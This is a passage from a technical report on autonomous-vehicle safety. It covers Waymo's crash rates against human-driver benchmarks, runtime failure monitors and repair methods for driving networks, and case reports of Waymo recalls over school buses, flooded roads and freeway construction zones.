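The 95% interval is 0.316 × e^(±1.96 × 0.125), or 0.25 to 0.40, which corresponds to a reduction of 60% to 75%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from Waymo's count of 64 crashes, so more data on human drivers would hardly narrow the interval.

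The same method shows which detailed results are reliable. Waymo cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers, and the interval for the ratio of the two rates, 0.02 to 0.37, is well below 1. They were hit from behind 40% less often, but that interval, 0.35 to 1.03, includes 1, so there may have been no difference. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but this was based on two crashes and is compatible with anything from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it.

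The interval accounts for chance but not for errors in judging which crashes to include. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported incidents, of which Teoh and colleagues classed 25 as police-reportable, 39 as possibly reportable and 308 as too minor. Counting only the 25 would put Waymo's rate 88% below that of human drivers, while counting all 372 would put it 84% above. The higher figure would compare every reported Waymo incident, however minor, with only the human crashes that reached the police.

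### Serious injuries become informative before deaths

In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers were involved in 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles. At that rate, they would have about six fatal crashes over the 271.3 million miles that Waymo has driven. A fleet with two-thirds fewer would have two over the same distance. The 95% interval for a count of two is 0.2 to 7.2, which includes six, so this result would not show that the fleet is safer than human drivers.

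If the fleet also has two-thirds fewer serious-injury crashes, it has about 19 where human drivers would have 58. The interval for a count of 19 is 11 to 30, far below 58, so the improvement is obvious for serious injuries even though the same improvement is undetectable for deaths. Waymo includes deaths in its serious-injury category but does not yet report them separately because it considers the mileage too small for a significant result.

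The serious-injury rate is an imperfect substitute for the death rate. A software change could lower it by reducing moderate crashes, yet fail to prevent a rare, deadly type, such as driving under a lorry's trailer at speed.

### How much the human benchmark matters

Waymo assumes that police records miss 32% of injury crashes, and raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to account for this. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. The airbag comparison uses no correction and also shows an 82% reduction, so unreported crashes cannot explain most of the difference between Waymo and human drivers.

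The choice of area can affect the human benchmark more than the correction for unreported crashes does. In San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, about five times the IIHS benchmark of about 1.3 that Teoh and colleagues used. Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, while the IIHS benchmark covers the wider urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's benchmark also corrects for unreported crashes, but that accounts for a factor of only about 1.5. Waymo's own crash rate of 0.67 is 90% below the higher benchmark but only 48% below the lower one. The higher benchmark is probably closer to the risk on Waymo's routes, because dense districts usually have more crashes per mile, but the size of the reduction depends heavily on how the benchmark is adjusted for area.

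Easier roads could also make Waymo look safer. Both comparisons leave out motorways, and none of the five cities has much snow. In the IIHS data, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. Slower roads would reduce severe injuries even if the software drove no better than a person. But 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human crashes. Neither team could correct for these differences because neither had mileage broken down by speed limit or lighting.

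Injuries are also less likely when a car is empty, and nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample had nobody inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared driverless vehicles from all companies with human-driven ones and found that someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. When the driverless vehicle was occupied, someone was injured in 44% of crashes, so empty vehicles accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which an airbag inflated fell by as much as injury crashes.

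Analysts also have to compare the same units. In 2022, American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi company counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing its rate with the 1.9 figure would make a fleet as safe as human drivers seem to crash over 70% more often.

Insurance claims avoid some of these problems. *Do autonomous vehicles outperform latest-generation human-driven vehicles?* (2024), a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, covered 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population. The reductions were 86% and 90% when compared with recent cars with modern driver assistance, so the age of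 human-driven cars explains little of the difference. But liability claims mainly reflect crashes for which someone blames the insured vehicle, so they miss many in which the other driver was clearly at fault.

### New software, remote assistance and recurrent faults

Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles combines many software versions, so the overall crash rate can hide a problem with one of them. At about 4 million miles a week, Waymo drives 10 million miles in two and a half weeks. Suppose a fleet has driven 170 million miles with 0.6 injury crashes per million, and an update then doubles the rate for the next 10 million. The overall rate rises only from 0.60 to 0.63. The new version alone would have about 12 crashes instead of the expected 6, but 12 or more would occur by chance about 2% of the time even if the rate had not changed. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes was 82% at 170 million,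 220 million and 271 million miles, which is evidence against a large and lasting deterioration, but a brief one could easily go unnoticed in these totals.

A fleet's crash record reflects how the company runs its service as well as how its software drives. When a Waymo car meets an unusual situation, it can ask a remote worker for information. If Waymo later had each worker help more cars, responses could slow and the crash rate could change even if the software stayed the same. This is hard to study with the federal data because they do not distinguish remote workers who advise a car from those who steer it.

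A fault can also keep recurring without much effect on a good average. Five more injury crashes from the same cause would lower Waymo's overall reduction only from 82.1% to 81.6%. Many faults cause no crash. In July 2026, NHTSA warned developers of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency services, including by blocking ambulances and driving into active emergency scenes, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). Crash rates don't include any harm a patient suffers because an ambulance arrives late.

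### Other companies

No comparable crash rates exist for most of Waymo's competitors. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 police-reportable crashes of driverless cars from Cruise, a robotaxi company that stopped driverless operation in October 2023, but could not calculate a rate. Chen and Shladover (2024) included Cruise in a comparison with Waymo and Uber drivers, but only for San Francisco. California's new mileage reports may eventually allow more comparisons.

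Because mileage data are missing, Jang compares the mix of crash types rather than crash rates, using a language model to sort the written accounts. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human-driven ones, at 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share, depending on which crashes counted as reportable. Crashes involving a turn across another vehicle's path also made up a smaller share, at 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share, but Jang could not confirm from the federal data how accurately the model had identified them.

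However, a larger share of crashes does not imply a higher crash rate. Rear-end crashes make up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes and 17% of those in its human benchmark, but Waymo has about half as many rear-end injury crashes per mile as the benchmark. The "all companies" comparison mostly reflects Waymo's crashes, which make up 79% of the driverless crashes in it.

Jang found two features of the federal data that can mislead analysts. Waymo's reports on driverless cars list no operator, while Cruise's listed a remote one, so selecting only reports with no operator yields 455 Waymo crashes and one crash involving another company. Towing is also a poor guide to severity, because companies often tow their own cars after minor damage. Only the automated vehicle was towed in 791 crashes, while the other vehicle was towed in 159. Counting any tow as a sign of severity made the share of reversing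 crashes seem ten times the human share, but no reversing crashes remained when Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle.

### Why disengagements make a poor ranking

The number of miles per disengagement depends on the safety driver as well as the software. Suppose company A tests in a busy city centre and tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel unsure. In 100,000 miles they take over 50 times, and 2 of those interventions prevent a crash. Company B tests on quiet suburban roads and tells its drivers to wait longer before taking over. Over the same distance they take over 10 times, and 5 of those interventions prevent a crash. B looks five times better in a ranking by disengagements, although without its drivers it would have crashed more often than A, despite testing on easier roads.

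Ranking companies by disengagements also rewards them for avoiding difficult streets and discouraging drivers from taking over, which makes testing less informative and more dangerous. The California DMV dropped its old disengagement reports partly because companies had to include routine and precautionary deactivations that had nothing to do with safety. Safety drivers now report a takeover only if a malfunction or degradation stops the system from driving reliably. This excludes many irrelevant takeovers, but it may also exclude cases in which the system worked as designed and misjudged a situation. Disengagements are still useful to a company's engineers, who can replay each one in simulation to see whether the car would have crashed.

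### Warnings before a crash

A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a limit tied to a claim in the safety case. For example, a manufacturer might claim that its car passes within 1 m of a pedestrian at over 30 km/h less than once per 100,000 miles. If the fleet does this eight times in 100,000 miles, the claim is very probably false, even if nobody has been hurt. A drone operator could set similar limits on the distance to obstacles or the battery charge left at landing.

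Near-crashes are much more frequent than crashes. In the 100-Car study, researchers at Virginia Tech recorded ordinary drivers for about a year and found 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes. With 11 times as many events, a change in the rate can be detected much sooner. Guo and colleagues (2010) analysed these data and found that the frequencies of crashes and near-crashes were strongly related, although near-crashes tended to understate the risk. The European Commission's comparison of following distance with time to collision also supports using such indicators, but both sets of data come from human drivers.

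Hard braking, which California now tracks, is more difficult to interpret. A car may brake hard because it detected a cyclist too late or because a child ran into the road, and a car that never detects the cyclist does not brake at all. Engineers therefore need to know what caused the braking as well as how often it happened.

Traffic violations are another possible warning. Since July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to Inside Global Tech. Philip Koopman told ABC7 News that a fine of a few hundred dollars means little to a large company, but he saw some merit in the argument that counting violations is enough to motivate it. The number of notices depends on where police are watching, so a company should also count violations from its own logs. With several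 years of mileage and crash data, analysts could check whether fleets with more violations or hard braking per mile later have more crashes.

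## Experiments on detecting and repairing anomalies after release

Analysts count traffic violations and hard braking over weeks of fleet data. In contrast, a runtime monitor inside the vehicle must flag an unfamiliar input or an approaching failure within seconds, so that the vehicle can slow down or switch to backup software. Engineers can also use the monitor's alarms to choose which recordings to examine, and repairs often start with those recordings.

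### Detecting unfamiliar images

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from that list. If engineers train it only on sunny drives, it rebuilds sunny roads well and snowy ones badly. Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, used this effect in a monitor called SelfOracle. For an image with N colour values xᵢ and rebuilt values xᵢ′, the reconstruction error is:

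e = (1/N) × Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)²

They calculated this error for images of normal driving and fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve that covers only positive values, to the results. For one set of images, the curve had a mean of 0.038. An engineer who accepts false alarms on 5% of normal images sets the threshold at 0.056, because 5% of the area under the curve lies above that value. For 1%, the threshold is 0.065. Setting the threshold requires no examples of failures. On the road, SelfOracle raises an alarm if the average error of the last few images exceeds the threshold. It uses an average so that one odd frame does not trigger an alarm.

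Stocco and Calzana tested three steering networks on three tracks in the Udacity driving simulator. The networks had learned to drive in sunshine, and the simulator then added darkness, rain, snow or fog. An alarm counted as a detection if it came in a three-second window that ended at least four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. The table gives the results for the autoencoder that detected the most failures at the 5% setting.

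| | 5% setting | 1% setting |
|---|---|---|
| Failures detected | 405 of 526 (77%) | 294 of 526 (56%) |
| False alarms in familiar conditions | 4.6% of windows | 0.2% |
| False alarms in altered weather or light | 11.9% of windows | 5.2% |
| Alarms in altered conditions that were correct | 28% | 32% |

The paper's introduction gives the 77% detection rate with a 1% false-alarm rate, but in the results the 1% setting detects only 56%. In familiar conditions, the 5% setting gives a false alarm about once a minute, and the 1% setting about once every 25 minutes. False alarms are more common in rain or darkness because a steering network can often cope with images that the autoencoder has never seen. DeepRoad's method for checking inputs, which Stocco and Calzana had to rebuild, detected 33% of the failures at the 5% setting.

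SelfOracle did almost as well when it had to give six seconds' warning. Stocco and Calzana advise caution about this result, because the simulated weather worsened gradually and the images were unusual long before each failure. There would be much less warning if low sun suddenly dazzled a camera.

### Uncertainty and internal activations

SelfOracle examines the images but not the steering network, so it has no direct way to notice that a badly trained network is about to fail on a sunny road. A deep ensemble does use the network. Engineers train several copies from different random starting weights and give each copy the same image. The variance of their N steering angles θₙ around the mean θ̄ measures the uncertainty:

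u = (1/N) × Σ (θₙ − θ̄)²

If five copies give angles of 1°, 2°, 2°, 2° and 3°, the mean is 2° and the variance is 0.4. If they give −6°, 0°, 2°, 6° and 8°, the mean is still 2° but the variance is 24, so the monitor raises an alarm. Monte Carlo dropout, the method from the Donkey Car experiment, needs only one network and switches off different neurons in each run.

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared both methods with SelfOracle and with ThirdEye, which analyses maps of the pixels that most influenced the steering. The comparison used 265 failures in the Udacity simulator, some in bad weather and others in sunshine with networks the researchers had deliberately made faulty. The percentages below are averages, and the first two numerical columns cover warnings one, two and three seconds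 ahead.

| Monitor | Alarms that were correct | Failures detected | Detected 3 s ahead | Detected in faulty networks | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 78% | 94% | 84% | 92% | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 | 96% | 94% | 84% | 93% | 17.7 ms |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 37% | 92% | 83% | 95% | 13.6 ms |
| SelfOracle | 60% | 79% | 64% | 57% | 12.8 ms |
| ThirdEye | 24% | 88% | 82% | 95% | Far slower |

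The four monitors that use the network detected at least 92% of the failures in faulty networks, while SelfOracle detected 57%. At the simulator's speed of 30 mph, a three-second warning leaves about 40 m to react. These results are probably optimistic, because Grewal and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best for each method on these same failures and counted false alarms only on sunny drives. Like DeepXplore, an ensemble cannot reveal a mistake that all its networks make, and the ensemble's copies all learn from the same images.

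Access to a network's internal activations may add less than these results suggest. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) studied VAD, an end-to-end planner, using recordings of real drives. They counted a planned path as a failure if it averaged more than 2 m from the human driver's path over the next three seconds, or if it hit a road user that the human's path avoided. By this definition, VAD failed in 31% of 5,119 frames.

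Small networks trained to predict these failures were scored by the area under the curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A monitor that used VAD's internal activations scored 0.844, one that used only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path scored 0.900, and one that used all of these inputs scored 0.890. Discarding the 20% of frames rated riskiest lowered the failure rate among the rest to 20.0% with the first monitor and 17.1% with the second. Predictions based on how unusual the activations for the camera images or the overhead view were, without training on failures, were close to chance.

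A monitor can also score well by relying on a shortcut. When Advani and colleagues predicted errors in the car's heading, using the driving command alone scored 0.795, because such errors mostly occur in turns. On sharply curved paths, every monitor performed close to chance. The tests were open-loop, so they cannot show how many of the predicted failures would have led to a crash.

### Checking the planned path

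A monitor can also check whether the planned path makes sense. The one in *ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses simple motion formulas to predict where the car and other road users will be over the next three seconds. It enlarges their outlines to allow for errors and checks whether the car's outline overlaps any other. If several recent checks find danger, a rule-based driving program takes control and returns it after an unbroken run of safe checks. The program also takes over when the car stands still for no valid reason, which might have helped Apollo when it stopped permanently at a stop sign.

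In simulation with three end-to-end driving systems, Argus prevented 64% of the safety violations. One of the two sets of tests gave the monitor perfect information about the car's surroundings, which a real car never has.

Some newer driving models output a sentence about the intended manoeuvre along with the path, so a monitor can check whether the two match. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) examined 150 such pairs from Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5, in simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives. It judged a third of the sentences unreliable, mostly because they did not fit the scene. One, for example, described a vehicle in the next lane as directly ahead.

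The path did not match the sentence in 26 of the 100 cases where the sentence was reliable. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. A mismatch is therefore a useful warning, but checking for mismatches would have missed two of the nine unsafe paths. Automating the comparison added errors. The best monitor's F1 score was between 0.65 and 0.82, depending on the language model used to judge the match, and false alarms were common.

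*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor that checks whether a car responds correctly to an unusual scene, for example by stopping for an overturned lorry. A model that combines images and text is first given a video without its outcome and predicts what the car should do. The monitor then compares this prediction with what the car did. Based on counts calculated from the published rates, it detected 85 of 110 wrong actions and raised false alarms on 15 of 125 correct ones. A simpler version that judged the whole video in one step detected 59 wrong actions and raised nine false alarms. All 235 videos were computer-generated.

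### Unsteady drone flights

The drone study *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* looked for warning signs in the commands of PX4-Avoidance, the obstacle-avoidance software from the testing competition. The researchers called a flight "uncertain" if the planned path kept changing erratically. Three of them looked at plots of the flight paths and labelled 731 simulated flights by majority vote. The flights came from an older set and a newer one with more varied obstacles.

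| | Older set (542 flights) | Newer set (189 flights) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe flights that were also uncertain | 123 of 138 (89%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |
| Uncertain flights that were also unsafe | 123 of 166 (74%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |

Some drones flew steadily into danger, and others changed course repeatedly but got through safely. Even a perfect detector of erratic planning would have missed 11% of the unsafe flights in the older set and 36% in the newer one.

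The team's monitor, Superialist, is an autoencoder that examines five seconds of the drone's commanded heading instead of camera images. Heading is informative because the drone has a single forward-facing camera and must turn to look for a way through. Superialist detected 93% of the uncertain flights in the older set and 84% in the newer one, and at least 90% of its alarms were correct in both sets. It was much worse at predicting danger. It detected 87% of the unsafe flights in the older set, with 74% of its alarms correct, but only 52% in the newer set, with 43% correct.

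On average, the first alarm came 42 seconds (older set) or 50 seconds (newer set) before the drone was within 1 m of an obstacle. This is far longer than in the car experiments, partly because a drone can hover while it searches for a path. In one flight, the first alarm came about 90 seconds after take-off, and the drone entered the unsafe area at about 300 seconds. A remote pilot would have had plenty of time to act on that alarm but little idea of when the danger would come. All the flights had two fixed boxes and no wind. In a real flight, gusts might also cause erratic commands and more false alarms.

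### Why most alarms can be false

Runtime monitors have the same problem as near-miss indicators, because failures are much rarer in normal driving than in these experiments. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of failures and raises a false alarm in 1% of safe segments, and one segment in 10,000 contains a failure. About 99% of its alarms would then be false. This failure rate is realistic for at least one system, since *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) estimated that openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system, came within 0.1 seconds of a collision in roughly one of every 10,000 simulated ten-second drives.

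| In one million segments | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 with a failure | 95 | 5 |
| 999,900 without a failure | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms (0.9%) are correct. With ten-second segments, the monitor raises an alarm about every 16 minutes and a correct one about every 29 hours. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 100 safe segments to about one in 10,500. If two such monitors made independent errors, requiring them to agree would increase the share of correct alarms to 47% and still catch 90% of failures. Two monitors that use the same camera are unlikely to make independent errors.

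The drone results change in the same way. In the older set, Superialist raised alarms in 87% of unsafe flights and 10% of safe ones. A quarter of all flights in that set were unsafe, because a search had placed the obstacles to cause trouble. If only 1% of flights in service were unsafe, about 8% of alarms would be correct, instead of 74%.

Whether such a monitor is useful depends on what happens after an alarm. Easing off the accelerator every 16 minutes may be acceptable, but braking hard on a motorway that often could cause crashes. Even the 0.9% figure is good for engineers searching recordings for failures, because they can find 95% of the failures by reviewing 1% of the segments.

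### From a group of failures to a retrained network

Repair usually begins by grouping similar failures. Suppose a fleet has recorded 300 images of cyclists its AI missed, and software that groups similar images puts 180 of them in one group. An engineer looks through the group and sees that most of the cyclists were riding at dusk in front of oncoming headlights.

The engineer then must find which part of the system failed. In the openpilot experiment, some failures arose between perception and planning. The planner received an estimated position for the car ahead and chose a path that would have been safe if the estimate had been correct. Retraining the planner would not correct a wrong estimate.

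If the perception network is at fault, engineers collect more images of cyclists at dusk from the fleet's recordings, or generate them, and label them. They set some of these images aside and retrain the network on the others together with the old data. They then test it on the images set aside to see whether it has learned to handle the situation or only the images it was trained on. In Aghababaeyan and colleagues' experiment, retraining on most of the images in a group corrected the network's errors on about two-thirds of the rest.

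Regression tests then check for errors that the retraining introduced. Suppose the new network detects 240 of the 300 cyclists but misses 100 pedestrians that the old one detected. It makes 140 fewer errors in total, so its average accuracy is higher, but releasing it would put pedestrians like these at risk. Averages, including those from DeepTest's retraining, can hide such losses, so engineers need to compare the two versions case by case.

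The regression suite also has to be large enough to catch rare failures. If an update breaks one in 1,000 situations that used to work, a random suite of 500 tests has a 39% chance of including at least one of them, and a suite of 3,000 has a 95% chance. Engineers can improve the odds by choosing situations similar to the new training data, where side effects seem most likely, but retraining can change the network's outputs anywhere.

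### Changing a few weights or the rules

Weight repair leaves most of the network unchanged to limit side effects. *Arachne* (2019) describes a tool that, before changing any weights, runs inputs the network gets wrong and looks for the weights most likely to be responsible. According to *NeuRecover* (2022), the tool in *Arachne* considers only weights connected to the final layer and ranks them by how strongly they affect the error and the output.

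Arachne then searches for better values with particle swarm optimisation. Each particle is one set of candidate values, and the particles move towards the best sets found so far. A candidate scores higher if it corrects the failures and keeps a sample of correct outputs correct. Arachne's developers later reported that its repairs also corrected about 61% of similar errors that the search had not used, without a large loss of overall accuracy.

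A repair that lowers accuracy only slightly can still introduce dangerous errors, and the sample of correct outputs cannot cover every situation. NeuRecover uses the network's training history to decide which weights to leave alone. In its developers' tests, it often caused less than a quarter as many new errors as an existing method. Both tools were developed mainly on image classification, so these results do not show how a repaired network would steer a car.

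Some failures can be repaired without changing a neural network. A car may have separate functions for following traffic, obeying speed limits and braking for pedestrians, with rules that determine which one controls the car when they conflict. Even when each function works correctly, the rules can give control to the wrong one, for example by letting the traffic-following function accelerate to close a gap when the pedestrian function is signaling the car to brake.

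ARIEL, a tool cited in *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), repairs such rules. Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues published it in 2020. It looks for the rules most involved in the failures, changes their conditions or order, and reruns the tests in a simulator, prioritizing the most severe failures. In two industrial systems with four functions each, it resolved the known conflicts in less than 16 hours. Engineers can read the changed rule, unlike a changed network weight. But ARIEL can detect side effects only in situations its tests include, and it cannot help if the network never detects the pedestrian.

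*FixDrive* (2025) applies a similar approach to Apollo, at a stated cost of $0.08 per violation. It writes short scripts that adjust how the car drives in particular situations. Its developers tested all 22 scripts in eight common scenarios, such as yielding to pedestrians and making U-turns, to see whether the car still completed its route without accidents. This regression test was small compared with the variety of situations a car meets in a day.

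### Running new software in shadow mode

Before updated software takes control of a vehicle, its developer can run it in shadow mode. The new software receives live sensor data and calculates what it would do, while a human driver or the old software drives. The vehicle saves a recording when their actions would differ, for example when the new software would have braked and the driver did not. This tests the software in real weather and traffic without letting it cause a crash.

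A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving eight hours a day, produces 2.88 million ten-second segments daily. If the new software disagrees with the system it is compared with in 0.1% of them, engineers have 2,880 recordings to sort every day. Many will show two equally safe choices, and in some the new software will be right. The car records no disagreement if both make the same mistake.

Shadow mode is also an open-loop test, so it has the same limits as the offline tests of steering networks. A constant steering error of 1° could take a car across the lane marking within a second, but in shadow mode it appears only as a small, steady difference in steering, because the driver in control keeps the car in the centre of the lane. Shadow mode also cannot show how other drivers would react to a car that braked earlier or left a larger gap. A drone's shadow planner is not tested on the view, wind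 or battery charge that its own route would have led to.

Engineers can replay a disagreement in a closed-loop simulator and let the new software drive from that moment on. The starting situation is real, but everything after it depends on the simulator's models of the vehicle and other road users.

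## Case reports of recalls, accidents and software fixes

When a fault gets past testing and into deployed vehicles, the record of how it was found and fixed often becomes public. In the United States, a company that decides its driving software has a safety defect must file a recall report with NHTSA describing the defect, its history and the remedy. For a robotaxi fleet, the remedy is usually a remote update, which the cars may already have when the company files the report.

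### Waymo and stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus and wait while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is extended. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street next to a bus that was letting children off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus near the children and passed the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. It considered earlier incidents likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

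Waymo's own monitoring had also found a problem, according to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In October, Waymo engineers investigated an increase in how often its cars passed stopped buses. They traced the increase to a software release of 20 August, which had reached most of the fleet in mid-September.

Waymo's cars already had a feature that moves them out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. The August release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. As a result, the software sometimes calculated that a Waymo car waiting for a school bus was holding up the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way. The error arose in an ordinary situation from the way these two parts of the system worked together. The tool ARIEL repairs similar conflicts between driving functions.

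A pre-release test could have caught this fault, since a stopped school bus is an obvious scenario for an American developer to include. However, the test would have had to be closed-loop and to continue for some time after the car stopped, because the car would have passed a test that ended as soon as it came to a halt.

On 30 October, Waymo decided to release a fix before its next regular update. Between 5 and 17 November, it updated all affected cars so that clearing the way no longer took priority over staying stopped for a bus. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. It covered 3,067 vehicles and listed 12 citations and no collisions.

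The Austin school district had meanwhile recorded 19 violations since the start of the school year. It complained in a letter that five of them came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured it that software updates were in place. Because the rollout continued until 17 November, some of those five cars may still have had the old software. On 24 November, NHTSA's director of defects investigation emailed Waymo to ask whether it would stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested, and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo announced the recall on 5 December but refused to suspend service, saying that its fixes were sufficient (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*).

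### A wrong answer from a remote worker

Violations continued after the update, and at least one had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up pupils. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

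The November update could have worked as intended and still not prevented this incident, because it corrected the priority between two driving functions. Here the car stopped correctly, but a remote worker gave it wrong information. Simulating the driving software alone would not reveal such a fault. A developer would have to include remote workers in the test, with the same images and time pressure as in real operation, or simulate wrong answers and check what the car does. As a safeguard, the car could ask a second worker when the first one's answer conflicts with what its cameras detect.

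### Whether the school-bus fix worked

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether an update had adequately remedied school bus safety violations. Most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished installing the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March 2026. NHTSA also wants to find the causes of the later incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The query is not a finding that the fix failed, and the public version of the filing hides the total number of incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post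 based on the filing.

Even if most incidents came after the update, their rate may have fallen. The August release had been in wide use for only about two months before Waymo completed the update, and the period afterwards was much longer. If there were ten incidents a month for the two months before the update and three a month for the ten months after it, 30 of the 50 incidents (60%) would have come after the update, even though the monthly rate had fallen by 70%.

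Waymo's violation rate in Austin probably fell after the November update, but the evidence is weak. Up to late November 2025, the district recorded an average of 1.5 violations a week. Education Week (2026) puts the total at 23 when the NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January, four more than in the November letter. At the old rate, the roughly six weeks of school in between would have produced nine more. If violations occur independently, the chance of four or fewer would be about 5%. But School Transportation News gives a total of 24 by mid-January, or five more in about five weeks of school, and the chance of five or fewer at the old rate is 24%. Neither calculation accounts for changes in how much Waymo drove in Austin. School Transportation News also reports that Waymo tested its cars with the district's buses in December, so any improvement may not have come from the November update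 alone.

A better measure would be the share of stopped school buses that the cars passed illegally. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). At 95% confidence, 3,000 encounters without a violation would support a violation rate below about one in 1,000. Waymo's statement about citations is weaker evidence because not every violation leads to a citation and the months since March include the summer holidays.

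### Flooded roads and closed freeways

Two recalls in spring 2026 show the difference between restricting where a car drives and correcting its software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns floods. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph speed limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, but still drove into it. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Because They Might Enter Freeway Construction* (2026) places the incident in San Antonio, Texas.

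NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns self-driving cars in freeway construction zones. In Phoenix, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the seven cars, told The Washington Times (2026) that it "started freaking out" near the merge.

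| | Flooded roads | Freeway construction zones |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles recalled | 3,791 | 3,871 |
| Incidents in the recall report | 1 | 13 |
| What went wrong | The car detected the water but did not stop | The software missed the construction zone, or gave priority to avoiding other hazards |
| Restriction on driving | From 20 April, none at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads | Limits on freeway driving from 19 May, which Waymo began to lift on 25 June |
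| Correction to the software | Still in development in May 2026 | Installed between 16 and 29 June 2026 |

In the flood case, perception worked but the decision was wrong. The fault may have been a gap in the specification. Stopping on a fast road can cause a rear-end crash, so somebody has to decide how much water justifies that risk. Testers can easily add water across a lane to a list of scenarios, but they would also have to vary its depth and the speed of the road. Waymo describes the fault only for higher-speed roads, so a test on a slow street might have missed it.

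Waymo restricted driving on the day of the flood incident, long before a software fix could have been ready. Such a restriction narrows the ODD, and for floods it depends on predicting where the water will be. About two weeks after the recall, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and problems with cars driving into flooded areas, according to SFist (2026). This suggests the original restriction was not enough. NHTSA's letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), required Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy.

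The freeway incidents involved both missed construction zones and wrong priorities. Twelve of the 13 happened on two days, so they are not 13 independent pieces of evidence.

Waymo's response in April also shows the limits of a fix based on particular places. After the Phoenix incidents, it restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to make the cars more aware of closures. The Bay Area incidents followed a month later, at cones in the road rather than ramp signs. A coverage checklist with a single entry for "freeway closure" would not have distinguished the two situations.

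The June software improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and made the car slow down when it might be in one. Waymo also gave remote workers more ways to help a car that had entered a zone. The real test of the software began when the cars returned to freeways on 25 June. Until then they could not enter freeway construction zones, so the absence of new incidents was no evidence that the software had improved.

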